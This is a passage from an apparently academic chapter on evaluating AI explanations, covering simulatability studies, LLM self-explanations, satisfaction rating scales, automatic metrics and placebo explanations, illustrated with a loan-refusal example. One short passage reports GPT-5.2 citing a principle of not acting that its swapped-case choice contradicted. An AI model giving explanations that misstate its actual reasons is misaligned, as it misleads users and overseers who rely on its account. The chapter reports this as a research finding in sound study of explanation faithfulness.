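- Weight of advice is |*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|, where *u*₁ is the person's estimate before seeing the prediction and *u*₂ is the estimate afterwards. If someone moves from $800,000 to $1,100,000 after the model predicts $1,200,000, the weight is 300,000 / 400,000 = 0.75.

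Weight of advice is 0 for a person who ignores the model's prediction and 1 for a person who adopts it. It can distinguish between two people whose final estimates are equally far from the prediction, when one moved a long way towards it and the other started close to it. It is undefined when a person's first estimate equals the prediction, because the formula would divide by zero.

People shown the small, visible model made the smallest simulation errors, as the researchers had expected. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than other people followed the eight-feature model with hidden weights. They would have done better to follow the model, since it was more accurate on average than people's own estimates.

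The last two apartments had one bedroom and either two or three bathrooms. The model overpriced them because it added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated prediction than people who could not, so their estimates were worse. The researchers found no significant difference in how far the two groups deviated from the prediction for the two-bathroom apartment. In a second experiment with 750 people, they divided the prices by ten to match typical American prices and got much the same results.

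In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew they would get advice. The researchers could then calculate weight of advice, which also did not differ significantly between the small visible model and the large hidden one. This time, seeing the weights did not make people worse at correcting the overpriced apartments.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two reasons for the change. One was anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards a number they have already seen. In the earlier experiments, people gave their final estimate while their guess at the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who could see the weights guessed well and so had a high number in front of them, while those who could not often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout and guessed too low. The other possible reason was that the weights distracted people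 from the layout, which they were more likely to notice if they had already estimated the price themselves.

The last experiment tested the second explanation on 800 people. They did not have to guess the model's prediction, so they had no guess to anchor on. Some saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who could see the model's weights were again worse at correcting its mistakes. With the warning, the researchers found no significant difference. The warning also improved people's estimates overall. The harm therefore did not depend on anchoring to a guess, and a designer may be able to prevent it without hiding the model.

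A loan officer who knows the lender's formula by heart could make the same kind of mistake. The officer might check that the musician's 9 points are correct without asking whether this year's income is typical. But the experiments covered one kind of model and one task, and the participants were not professionals. An estate agent might have noticed the third bathroom without a warning.

### Noticing what an explanation leaves out

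People can also misunderstand an explanation by reading more into it than it contains. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* by letting people answer "true", "false" or that the explanation does not settle the matter.

In one study, 200 people in the United Kingdom each saw four types of explanation of models that estimated the risk of a chronic disease from measurements such as glucose and body mass index. For each type, they judged one statement about something the explanation contained and another about something relevant that it left out, so the correct answer to the second was "cannot infer". For example, a bar chart of feature importance shows how much the model uses insulin overall, but not whether more insulin raises or lowers the predicted risk.

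| Explanation | What it shows | Correct about what it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How the result for one person changes as two features vary | 85% |
| Feature importance | How much each feature matters to the model overall | 68% |
| Counterfactual | A change that would give one person a different result | 53% |
| Model architecture | The equation or tree itself | 50% |

People did much worse on questions about what the explanations left out. The best result was 39%, for counterfactuals, while random guessing among the three answers would get a third right. People understood the decision surface and feature importance best, but these were also among the explanations they most often read too much into.

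Confidence did not reliably predict these mistakes. People who correctly judged what an explanation contained were more confident than people who got it wrong. But when information was missing, those who read too much into feature importance or the model itself were significantly more confident than those who recognized that it was missing.

Suppose the lender writes to Ana that one more year in her job would have been enough, and then asks her whether years in the job count for more than missed payments. She can't tell from the letter, but she may well say yes because it mentions only her job. In fact, one missed payment cancels out four years in a job. She would still get full marks if she were tested only on what another year would do.

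Xuan and colleagues used simple models and explained them accurately, so people's mistakes did not come from false explanations. But each person judged only one statement of each kind per explanation, so some of the differences between explanations may be due to the particular statements used. Some people may also have avoided answering "cannot infer" because it felt like giving up. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people often read too much into explanations than it is for a ranking of the four explanations.

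### Explanations that language models write

A language model can produce a fluent explanation of almost any answer it gives. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict the model's other answers. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question and the answer from the language model GPT-4, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. They did this first without GPT-4's explanation of its original answer and then with it.

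The accuracy of participants' predictions rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a gain of about 14 correct predictions with 700 made in each phase. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some explanations made people change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

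To compare such results with others, it helps to allow for how much room people had to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, subtract the accuracy of predictions without the explanation from the accuracy with it, which gives the simulatability gain. They then divide this by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

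A value of 1 means that explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they did not help, and a negative value means that they misled. The value is 0.020 / 0.386, or about 5%, for Hong and Roth's participants, and 0.183 / 0.383, or about 48%, for the "why" explanations of Lim, Dey and Avrahami's small tree. People without explanations did almost equally well in the two studies, but the tasks were very different. A sentence can include everything relevant about one path through a small tree, whereas an explanation of one GPT-4 answer may omit what determines the next answer.

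Mayne and colleagues obtained better results than Hong and Roth, but they used language models instead of people to make the predictions. They tested explanations by 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differed in at most two features. The normalised gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those other models wrote for the same answers, which suggests that the model's own explanations contained some information an outsider could not work out.

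About 5–15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, the language model GPT-5.2 had to choose whether to let a car kill four men or make it swerve and kill four women. It chose not to swerve and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

The benefit does not appear on every task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that ordinary explanations by two language models gave five predicting models no advantage. After the researchers trained the two models to explain themselves, their explanations helped weak predictors but hurt strong ones, because the explanations made specific claims that were often wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), which also used a language model as the predictor, found that rewriting evidence in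 more fluent prose added very little and that the information in the explanation mattered more.

Predictions are harder to score when the output is a paragraph rather than a yes or no. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) dealt with this by splitting each explanation into small claims. Human annotators then judged whether each claim allowed any prediction about the model's output for a changed input, and whether that prediction was right.

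Language models are doubtful substitutes for people as predictors, although they are cheap to use. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised the accuracy of a strong language model by about 15 percentage points and that of a weaker one by about 31, averaged over several kinds of question and explanation. People saw only part of the material, and explanations raised their accuracy on it by two points. On that part, the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

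Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that a language model asked to predict a system's outputs may barely use the explanations it is given. They studied systems that sort texts into classes, for example biographies by the subject's profession. The system had got half the test cases wrong, so always predicting the true class would have scored 50%. On several sets of texts, a language model scored above 70% with only a description of the task and the class names. It must therefore have made many of the same mistakes as the system, without seeing any explanations or examples of the system's behaviour.

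Hiding the class names created a different problem, because the predictor then did best with an "explanation" that only revealed which class was which. In the lender's case, this would be like labelling the two results "group 1" and "group 2", then revealing in a letter that "group 2" means refused. The letter would improve predictions a lot but give no reason for any refusal. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an empty explanation as a check, and using many cases that the system gets wrong.

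The second recommendation makes sense for people too. If the lender's system is usually right, an experienced officer can predict most of its results by judging who deserves a loan. Cases where the two would disagree show whether the officer knows how the system works.

### Which sentence changed the next one

Understanding can be tested differently when a model reasons in writing before it answers, because readers may think they can see how one step led to another. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, checked whether one step did lead to another by deleting one sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and having the model write a later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause.

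Eighty people then tried to pick the cause from four sentences, in 50 questions about simple arithmetic problems. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was usually wrong.

In one example, the model wrote that each sprint in the problem was 60 metres long. The correct answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although the natural choice is the earlier sentence that states this distance. Without the "Hmm" sentence, the model began to plan what to work out first.

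The result is a good reason not to treat such text as a record of causes, but it doesn't show that readers failed to follow the arithmetic. A remark can affect which sentence comes next without affecting the final answer. A reader who looks for the sentence that supports a step is also answering a different question from the one Levy and colleagues scored.

### What a good score proves

People can predict a system's outputs well without having learned its rule. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 20 students think aloud as they predicted a model's decisions about things like wine quality. Many compared the new case with ones they remembered. One student chose a label because an earlier wine had similar alcohol and sulphate values.

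The researchers then tested 335 people online and inferred each person's method by checking which of several simulated methods best matched their answers. Some people saw bars showing how strongly each feature counted for or against a decision. While the bars were visible, these people's answers best matched the method of adding them up. This method gives good predictions but requires little knowledge of the model, because the bars already show what each feature contributes. Once the bars were removed, only 32–65% still seemed to use this method, depending on the data. The others seemed to rely on remembered cases and a few features they thought important.

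When the bars showed how much each feature mattered but not in which direction, 22–35% of people seemed to ignore them. Even so, once the bars were removed, people who had practised with either kind generally did better than people who had never had any, so they had learned something that lasted. Bin Rawshan and colleagues inferred people's methods from patterns in their answers. They had also excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension check, so the general public would probably do worse.

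A tester can make memory less useful by choosing cases unlike the ones people have seen. If everyone with a high income in Ana's examples got a loan, she might predict approval for someone who earns 60,000, has missed three payments and is new in the job. But the formula gives that person 18 − 12 + 0 = 6 points, so the lender refuses.

People can make good predictions, even on unfamiliar cases, and still give a wrong account of the rule. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would sort wavy curves into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. A coloured band marked this stretch, but for some people the researchers shifted the band so that only part of it overlapped the stretch.

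| Share of the marked stretch in the right place | Average accuracy | People who named the real rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Given fully correct explanations, 23 people correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases, where guessing would get half right on average. Only 12 of them could name the rule afterwards, while nine named a wrong one and two named none. Those 11 are unlikely to have been lucky, since a person who guesses has about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right. They may have learned to match shapes under the coloured band with classes, or known the rule but been unable to put it into words.

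The average for fully correct explanations also combines people who predicted very well with others who did hardly better than chance. If the lender found that applicants predicted 69% of results correctly after reading a letter, it should check whether most had learned a little or a few had learned a lot. A few people could name the rule but did not predict well. This was more common when the band was 15% out of place, perhaps because it sometimes directed them to the wrong part of the curve, so they couldn't tell where to apply the rule.

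Success in a joint task is even weaker evidence of understanding, because people can do well by deferring to a good system. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026), 236 people estimated house prices with an AI's help. Some received counterfactual explanations that gave a range of values, as if the lender told Ana that any income from 33,334 upwards would be enough. Others received a single-value counterfactual, a list of important features or no explanation.

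People who had ranges came significantly closer to the true house price than people without explanations when they could see the AI's prediction, but not significantly closer than people with other explanations. When participants later had to predict the AI's output from the details of the house alone, no group did significantly better than another. People who had ranges were also more willing to let the AI decide, at least when they had all the details of the house.

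Röber and colleagues describe the better price estimates as evidence that people understood the model better. A simpler interpretation is that the ranges made people follow the model more, which improved their estimates because it was usually more accurate than they were. People did not predict the model's output any better, which supports this interpretation.

The same problem would arise if the lender judged an explanation by how many good decisions its officers made with it. Suppose the system gives the right recommendation for 90 of 100 applicants. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes 90 good decisions but catches none of the ten errors. An officer who overrules five of the wrong recommendations and five of the right ones also makes 90 good decisions (85 + 5), but catches five errors.

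The lender therefore needs to count separately how often officers accept right recommendations and how often they overrule wrong ones. It can also test their knowledge directly. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) describes an experiment that tested people after they had worked with a model, with eight questions on how the model works and eight on identifying its errors. An officer who made good decisions but failed both sets would probably have been relying on the system. An officer who passed the first set but failed the second would more closely resemble the people who could see the price of a bathroom and still overpaid for the third bathroom.

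## Asking people to rate explanations

Testing what officers know about a model takes time, and somebody has to write and mark the questions. Showing people an explanation and asking what they think of it is much easier. Researchers usually do this with a rating scale, a list of statements that people agree or disagree with from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7. The answers measure perceived understanding, which is what people feel they know rather than what they can show they know on a test.

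### The Explanation Satisfaction Scale

Robert Hoffman and three colleagues published one such scale in *Metrics for Explainable AI*. They define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. Users rate eight statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table matches each statement with the criterion closest to it.

| What the user agrees or disagrees with | Closest criterion |
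|---|---|
| I understand how the system works | Interpretability |
| The explanation is satisfying | None |
| It has enough detail | Intelligibility |
| It seems complete | Transparency, but only as an impression |
| It tells me how to use the system | Intelligibility |
| It is useful to my goals | Intelligibility |
| It shows me how accurate the system is | Intelligibility, for someone who relies on the output |
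| It lets me judge when to trust the system and when not to | Intelligibility, for someone who relies on the output |

The scale doesn't measure transparency, because Ana can't compare the lender's letter with its program. It also has no statement about whether the explanation is true, and its statement about accuracy concerns the system. If the lender told Ana that it refused her because she rents, even if that wasn't the reason, she could honestly agree that she understood how the system works, that the letter seemed complete and that it was useful to her goals.

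### How the designers checked the scale

Hoffman and colleagues began with nine statements and showed them to 35 people at a meeting of researchers funded by DARPA. Each person marked every statement as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If a share *p* of the judges called a statement essential or useful, its content validity ratio was

ratio = 2*p* − 1

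The ratio is 1 if all the judges approved of the statement and 0 if half of them did. The averages for professional groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, which corresponds to approval by about 72% to 80% of judges. The designers dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, that many judges found confusing. It was the only statement where agreement counted against the explanation.

This check was lenient, because a statement would get a perfect ratio if every judge called it useful, even if none called it essential. Most of the judges also built or studied explanations, and people in Ana's position might have wanted other statements, such as one about whether the explanation helps them contest a decision.

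The next check was Cronbach's alpha, which measures how far people who agree with one statement also agree with the others. For *k* statements with equally varied answers and an average correlation of *r* between them,

alpha = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Alpha rises with both the number of statements and the correlation. If *r* is 0.4, alpha is 0.67 for three statements and 0.84 for eight. Researchers commonly accept values above 0.7, and the satisfaction scale reached 0.86. A high alpha suggests that the statements measure much the same thing, but doesn't identify what that is. Alpha would also be high if applicants agreed with all eight statements whenever a letter was polite.

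Finally, eight students and junior researchers used the scale to rate good and bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone navigation. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but only marginally significant with so few people. The published scale has eight statements rated from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 40 points, so they must have used a different version.

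The bad explanations were sparse, contained irrelevant details and were partly false, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these faults people noticed. The bad explanation of hurricane forecasts was that a computer looks up past hurricanes that started in the same place and picks the path they took most often. This is wrong but easy to follow, and someone who knew nothing about forecasting could well find it satisfying.

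### Judging an explanation on its own merits

*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a journal version of the earlier paper, includes the same designers' checklist for what they call the goodness of an explanation. Researchers who did not build the system answer yes or no to seven statements about an explanation, without considering any particular user's situation. Users rate their satisfaction only after working with the system. The lender could ask statisticians from another department to complete the checklist before it sends any letters, and later ask applicants how satisfied they were.

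The distinction is sensible, but the checklist's wording doesn't support it well. The checklist includes statements that the explanation is satisfying and that it "helps me understand" how the system works, so a statistician who ticks "yes" is reporting a reaction, much as Ana would. An independent judge could also compare the letter with the program, which Ana can't do, but none of the seven statements requires this.

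The 2023 version of the satisfaction scale leaves out the statement about trust. It also comes with a warning that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed".

### A scale for explanations by language models

*How well can a large language model explain business processes* (Fahland, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) introduces a scale that separates perceived fidelity from perceived interpretability. GPT-4 explained why pizzas arrived late, why a city took so long to process parking fines and why loan offers were delayed. Fidelity here refers to whether an explanation is true of the business process, not to how GPT-4 produced it.

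| Part of the scale | Quality | What people rate |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fidelity | Completeness | Whether it contains all the relevant information |
| | Soundness | Whether it is true |
| | Causability | Whether it gives the reasons for what happened |
| Perceived interpretability | Clarity | Whether it is unambiguous |
| | Compactness | Whether it is short and simple |
| | Comprehensibility | Whether it fits the reader's understanding of the problem and how to react |

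To choose the statements, Fahland and colleagues wrote five for each quality, and five each for curiosity about the problem and trust in the language model. In each of three rounds, five new judges sorted the statements into the eight categories without being told where they belonged. The researchers reworded statements that judges often misplaced and kept the best three in each category. Judges had sorted the final statements about trust and curiosity correctly 96% of the time, but those about comprehensibility only 47% of the time. Comprehensibility is the quality closest to intelligibility, and judges often confused it with clarity. This suggests it is hard to ask people whether an explanation meets their needs without also asking whether it is well written.

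The scale measures interpretability and fidelity separately, whereas the satisfaction scale combines them, and people's ratings of the two can move in different directions. In the case about parking fines, people rated explanations that GPT-4 wrote with or without extra information about causes. On a scale from 1 to 7, interpretability was 2.56 with the information and 3.63 without it, while fidelity was 3.71 with it and 3.23 without. (The paper labels the two groups inconsistently, and these figures follow the labelling that fits its conclusions.) Only the difference in interpretability was statistically significant. Fahland and colleagues report an effect on fidelity after allowing for trust and curiosity, but the test they cite covers trust, curiosity and the extra information together, so it doesn't show the effect of the information alone.

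Trust also seems to have influenced the ratings. In the pizza case, people who trusted the language model more gave its explanation higher ratings for both fidelity and interpretability. Fidelity ratings may therefore partly reflect what people already thought of the tool.

The 47 people in the analysis also saw a correct explanation, written by the researchers, beside each of GPT-4's, and rated GPT-4's against it. Ana would have no correct explanation to compare with a letter, so she could rate only how believable the letter was.

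### Informativeness, clarity and automatic scores

In 2019, Clinciu and Hastie proposed judging written explanations by subjective measures. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) collected such ratings for *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* to find out whether a program could replace human raters.

In one study, 85 people explained three Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing how some events make others more or less likely. In one network, a burglary or an earthquake can set off an alarm. Another 56 people rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness (how relevant the information is) and clarity (how clear the meaning is).

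The raters often disagreed, and one person could find an explanation very clear while another found it very unclear. Even after Clinciu and colleagues removed explanations on which opinion was almost evenly divided, agreement was only 0.38 for informativeness and 0.32 for clarity, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.82, so people mostly gave an explanation similar marks for both. One exception was "The grass is getting wet", which got 7 for clarity and 1.5 for informativeness as an explanation of a diagram about clouds, rain and a sprinkler.

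The automatic measures compare an explanation with a model answer, in this study one that people had given top marks. Some measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count shared words or phrases. Others, such as BERTScore and BLEURT, use a language model to compare meanings. The table shows how closely some of them matched people's ratings. A score of 1 would mean that a measure ranked the explanations exactly as people did.

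| Automatic measure | What it compares | Correlation with informativeness | Correlation with clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | Single words | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| BLEU-4 | Phrases of up to four words | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | Longest shared sequence of words | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| BERTScore | Meanings | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| BLEURT | Meanings and words | 0.39 | 0.34 |

Measures of meaning did better, but even the best was a poor substitute for asking people. Studies of other material had similar results. *e-ViL* (2021) compared automatic measures with people's scores for 3,566 explanations of answers about images, and found correlations no higher than 0.293. *Chain of Explanation* (2022) tested explanations of why a post contains implied hate speech, and found that BLEURT did best, with correlations of 0.5 for informativeness and 0.41 for clarity.

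Counting shared words can favour a false explanation over a true one, as Ana's case shows. Suppose the model answer is "You were refused because you missed a payment". The false letter "You were refused because you rent" shares five of its six words with this answer, while a true one, "Your application failed on account of an unpaid instalment", shares none.

A better automatic measure would still only predict which explanations people like. The raters in this study could check each explanation against the diagram, but applicants can't check a letter against the lender's program. A measure that matched applicants' ratings perfectly would therefore reproduce their mistakes.

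### Ratings against decisions

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the explanations that people rate highly are also the ones that help them decide well. Participants saw 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether fat made up more than a certain share of each meal's nutrients. The AI was right 75% of the time. Participants who received explanations saw one type for half of the photographs and a second type for the other half. One type showed four other meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

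In the first study, 183 people were told the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the second, 102 others made the decision themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's recommendations and its explanations.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
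| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding with the AI's help** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preference reversed when the task changed. In the first study, they preferred explanations that showed similar meals, although these did not help them predict any better. In the second, they preferred the list of ingredients, although they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. They also reported understanding the recommendations equally well with both types of explanation.

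The drawback of choosing the more popular explanation would be easy to miss. With an AI that is right three times in four, people shown similar meals would make about 74% of decisions correctly, compared with about 73% for people shown the list. Most of the difference comes from cases where the AI is wrong, when a loan officer most needs to be able to disagree with it.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that effort explains the reversal. People who were predicting the AI had to study the explanations, so they preferred the type that took less thought. People who made their own decisions could skip the explanation and accept the recommendation, and they may have thought the AI more competent when it gave them more to think about. A further study fits this account. Its 11 participants made their own decisions but had to think aloud, which probably made them study the explanations, and eight preferred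 the similar meals.

The two main studies had different participants, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both with almost the same design and got the same main results. But the evidence is more directly about decisions than about understanding. For example, the AI once misidentified churros with chocolate as sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Someone who saw the churros beside four similar-looking plates could notice the mistake without knowing anything else about how the AI worked.

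People can also give high ratings to misleading explanations. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebo explanation is text that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the decision. Ana's lender could write, "We refused you because the score we calculated from your data was too low." Researchers use placebos to find out how much of a good rating comes from being given any explanation at all. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues showed that people may accept an empty excuse for a small inconvenience. In a 2019 study of a system that recommends healthy choices, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues found that placebo explanations raised people's trust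 in the system as much as real ones did.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared placebo explanations with "actionable" ones, which contain information that people can use in later cases. The 189 participants chose the ages at which imaginary Americans should start to claim Social Security, the state pension, to get the most money. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer, which came from a calculator, and two of the three groups also received an explanation. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebo was that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The actionable explanation was that the person would live a long time and should file late to increase the monthly payments.

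All three groups then took a test without explanations. The group that had received actionable explanations was off by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for the placebo group and 2.87 for the no-explanation group. Its advantage over the placebo group was significant. Shymanski and colleagues found a significant advantage over the no-explanation group in the bonuses people earned for accuracy, but not in the errors themselves.

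Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people found placebos and actionable explanations equally satisfying, but their results support this for only one of the three ratings they collected. In the table, a negative correlation means people with smaller errors gave higher ratings.

| Rating | What people agreed or disagreed with | Placebo compared with actionable | Correlation with test error |
|---|---|---|---|
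| Satisfaction with the AI | They enjoyed it and its explanations satisfied them | Equal to within half a point out of 7 | −0.07 |
| Explanatory power | The explanations helped them understand | Neither a difference nor equality shown | −0.32 |
| Satisfaction with practice | The practice prepared them for the test | Neither a difference nor equality shown | −0.39 |

Whether people liked the AI was almost unrelated to how well they did. The other two ratings followed performance to some extent, so ratings can sometimes reflect learning. This seems to depend on whether people rate how much they enjoyed an explanation or what it enabled them to do.

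Even these correlations probably make the ratings look more accurate than they are. People saw the right answer and their bonus after every case in the test, and they gave their ratings only at the end. Someone who had just earned a large bonus had good reason to agree that the practice had prepared them well. Ana would have no such results when she rated a letter, so the lender would have to test her to find out whether she had understood it.

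### Ratings before and after a test

People may lower their ratings once they have to use what they think they know. Rozenblit and Keil found this kind of overconfidence about everyday objects, and *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested for it in explanations of AI. According to Shymanski and colleagues, insufficient local explanations gave people, especially non-experts in the subject, an illusion of understanding the system. They rated their understanding lower after taking a test of their mental model.

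This could easily happen to Ana. She reads that one more year in her job would have been enough, finds the letter clear and rates her understanding 5 out of 5. The lender then asks what a second missed payment would do to her score, and she realises she doesn't know, because the letter never mentioned missed payments.

The lower rating is probably more accurate in such a case, but a test can also make people underrate their understanding. Ana may have only wanted to know how to get a loan, which she could learn from the letter. Difficult questions about other applicants might still make her doubt that she had understood the letter.

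Baer and colleagues asked people to predict how a simulated AI would classify curves, and to rate the explanations and their own understanding. The ratings were related to how well people predicted only when the explanations were fully correct. When the explanation's coloured band was partly in the wrong place, people who gave high ratings did not reliably predict better than people who gave low ones. This exploratory analysis suggests that ratings are least informative when the explanation is wrong, and users usually have no other way to tell that it is.

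Hong and Roth found a similar gap with explanations by a language model, which raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy.

### What ratings record that tests miss

Explanations that lead to the same test score can take different amounts of effort. People who predicted the AI's judgments of meals were right equally often with both types of explanation, but 61% said the list of ingredients took more thought. A lender that measured only accuracy would rate the two types equally, even though applicants might give up on the harder one.

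Ratings can also reveal needs that the test questions didn't cover. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) had ten novices and ten experts use three kinds of chart to explain models in a program that requires no coding. At least 80% of participants completed each task, but on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale the experts were more critical than the novices of how detailed and complete the explanations were. The overall difference between the groups was only marginally significant, and the experts may have had higher standards. Still, their criticisms gave the designers something to investigate that the completion rates had not shown.

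Ratings are direct evidence of whether people find an explanation clear, tiring, acceptable or incomplete. They are weak evidence of intelligibility, because people are better at judging whether an explanation addresses their question than whether they have understood the answer. They can't replace a test of interpretability, and they are evidence of transparency or faithfulness only if the raters can compare the explanation with the system.

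Low ratings are therefore more useful to a lender than high ones. If most applicants find a letter confusing, the lender should find out why, but a letter that everyone likes could still be the letter about renting.

A low rating doesn't always mean the explanation is bad. Lim and Dey (2011) found that explanations improved people's impressions of context-aware systems that were highly certain, but harmed their impressions of systems that behaved appropriately while showing low certainty. Suppose an officer learns that the lender's system was barely more confident in refusing the freelance musician's loan than in approving it. The officer may think less of the system even if the refusal was right, and will probably check the next unusual applicant more carefully. If the lender removed the certainty information to get better ratings from the officer, it would lose that extra check.

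## Designing a study that keeps the three criteria apart

A lender comparing its letters needs to measure transparency, interpretability and intelligibility separately, because ratings only measure how much people like each letter. Two of these measures require different groups of participants, and the third requires none.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real task, or a shortened version of it, with the explanations. In a human-grounded evaluation, people who may have no special training do a simplified task, such as predicting the result for an invented applicant. In a functionally-grounded evaluation, researchers calculate a proxy for quality, such as the number of features in a formula, without testing the explanations on people.

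Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed these levels only for interpretability, which they define broadly. The table applies the levels to the working senses of all three criteria.

| Level | Transparency | Interpretability | Intelligibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users on the real task | Nothing that a check of the program would not show | Weak evidence, because experience also helps people predict | The best evidence, for those users and that task |
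| People on a simplified task | Nothing that a check of the program would not show | The best evidence, because researchers control what people have seen | Shows only whether people can reach a goal that researchers gave them |
| No people | The best evidence, if researchers compare the explanation with the program | Indirect evidence, if earlier tests on people support the stand-in | None |

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend evaluation without human subjects mainly for types of model that human tests have already shown to be interpretable. They also allow it when a method is at an early stage or when experiments on people would be unethical. A lender that cut its formula from five features to three could not assume that applicants would find it easier to use until someone had shown that people predict better with fewer features.

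### Four letters for three groups

One study can combine the levels. Suppose researchers recruit loan applicants, loan officers and auditors, and randomly give each person one of four letters about Ana's refusal:

- **No explanation:** "We have refused your application."
- **Placebo:** "We refused you because the score we calculated from your data was too low."
- **Counterfactual:** "With one more year in your job you would have been approved."
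- **Formula:** the full formula, the pass mark and Ana's recorded values.

The first two letters are controls. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing explanations with ones written by people. Adding a letter by an experienced loan officer would show how much better the automatic letters could be, but the study would need more participants.

The researchers check **transparency** first, without participants. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar on evaluating explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly advise making sure that an explanation is technically correct before testing it on users. The researchers list ten facts about the calculation: the three features, their three weights, the pass mark and Ana's three values. The formula letter discloses all ten. The counterfactual letter discloses one, that job length counts, and the other letters disclose none.

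They then check that each letter's disclosures are true. For the counterfactual, they run the program on Ana's data with three years in the job instead of two. For the formula, they compare its results with the program's for several hundred applicants, including some whose incomes are not round numbers, in case the program drops fractions. The researchers should publish the list as well as the count, because the ten facts are not equally important.

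**Interpretability.** Participants predict the lender's decision about a new applicant while they can still see their letter. Each person gets one of four applicants at random. The last three columns show whether someone with a mistaken belief would predict correctly.

| New applicant | Score and result | "Only a good income counts" | "Only a clean record counts" | "Everyone needs three years in the job" |
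|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000, no missed payments, one year | 7, refused | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 50,000, one missed payment, new in the job | 11, approved | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| 20,000, no missed payments, three years | 9, approved | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 40,000, two missed payments, three years | 7, refused | Wrong | Right | Wrong |

Each belief gives the right answer for two of the four applicants, which is no better than tossing a coin or always answering "approved". The last belief is especially important to guard against because people could easily get it from the counterfactual letter. If every applicant with three years in the job passed the test, people who held that belief would appear to understand the system perfectly.

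**Intelligibility.** Each group gets a task that fits its goal.

| Group | Goal | Task | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | Get a loan | Say what would get Ana the loan: another year in her job, a new job at 34,000, either or neither | 25% |
| Loan officers | Know when to rely on the system | Accept a result for a new applicant or send it for checking, when the researchers have falsified half the results | 50% |
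| Auditors | Check the system against a policy | Say whether a missed payment costs more than three years in a job earn: yes, no or cannot tell | 33% |

The correct answers are "another year" for applicants and "yes" for auditors. An auditor who has only the counterfactual and answers "cannot tell" has recognised what the letter leaves out, but has not achieved the goal. The researchers should therefore count such answers separately from wrong ones.

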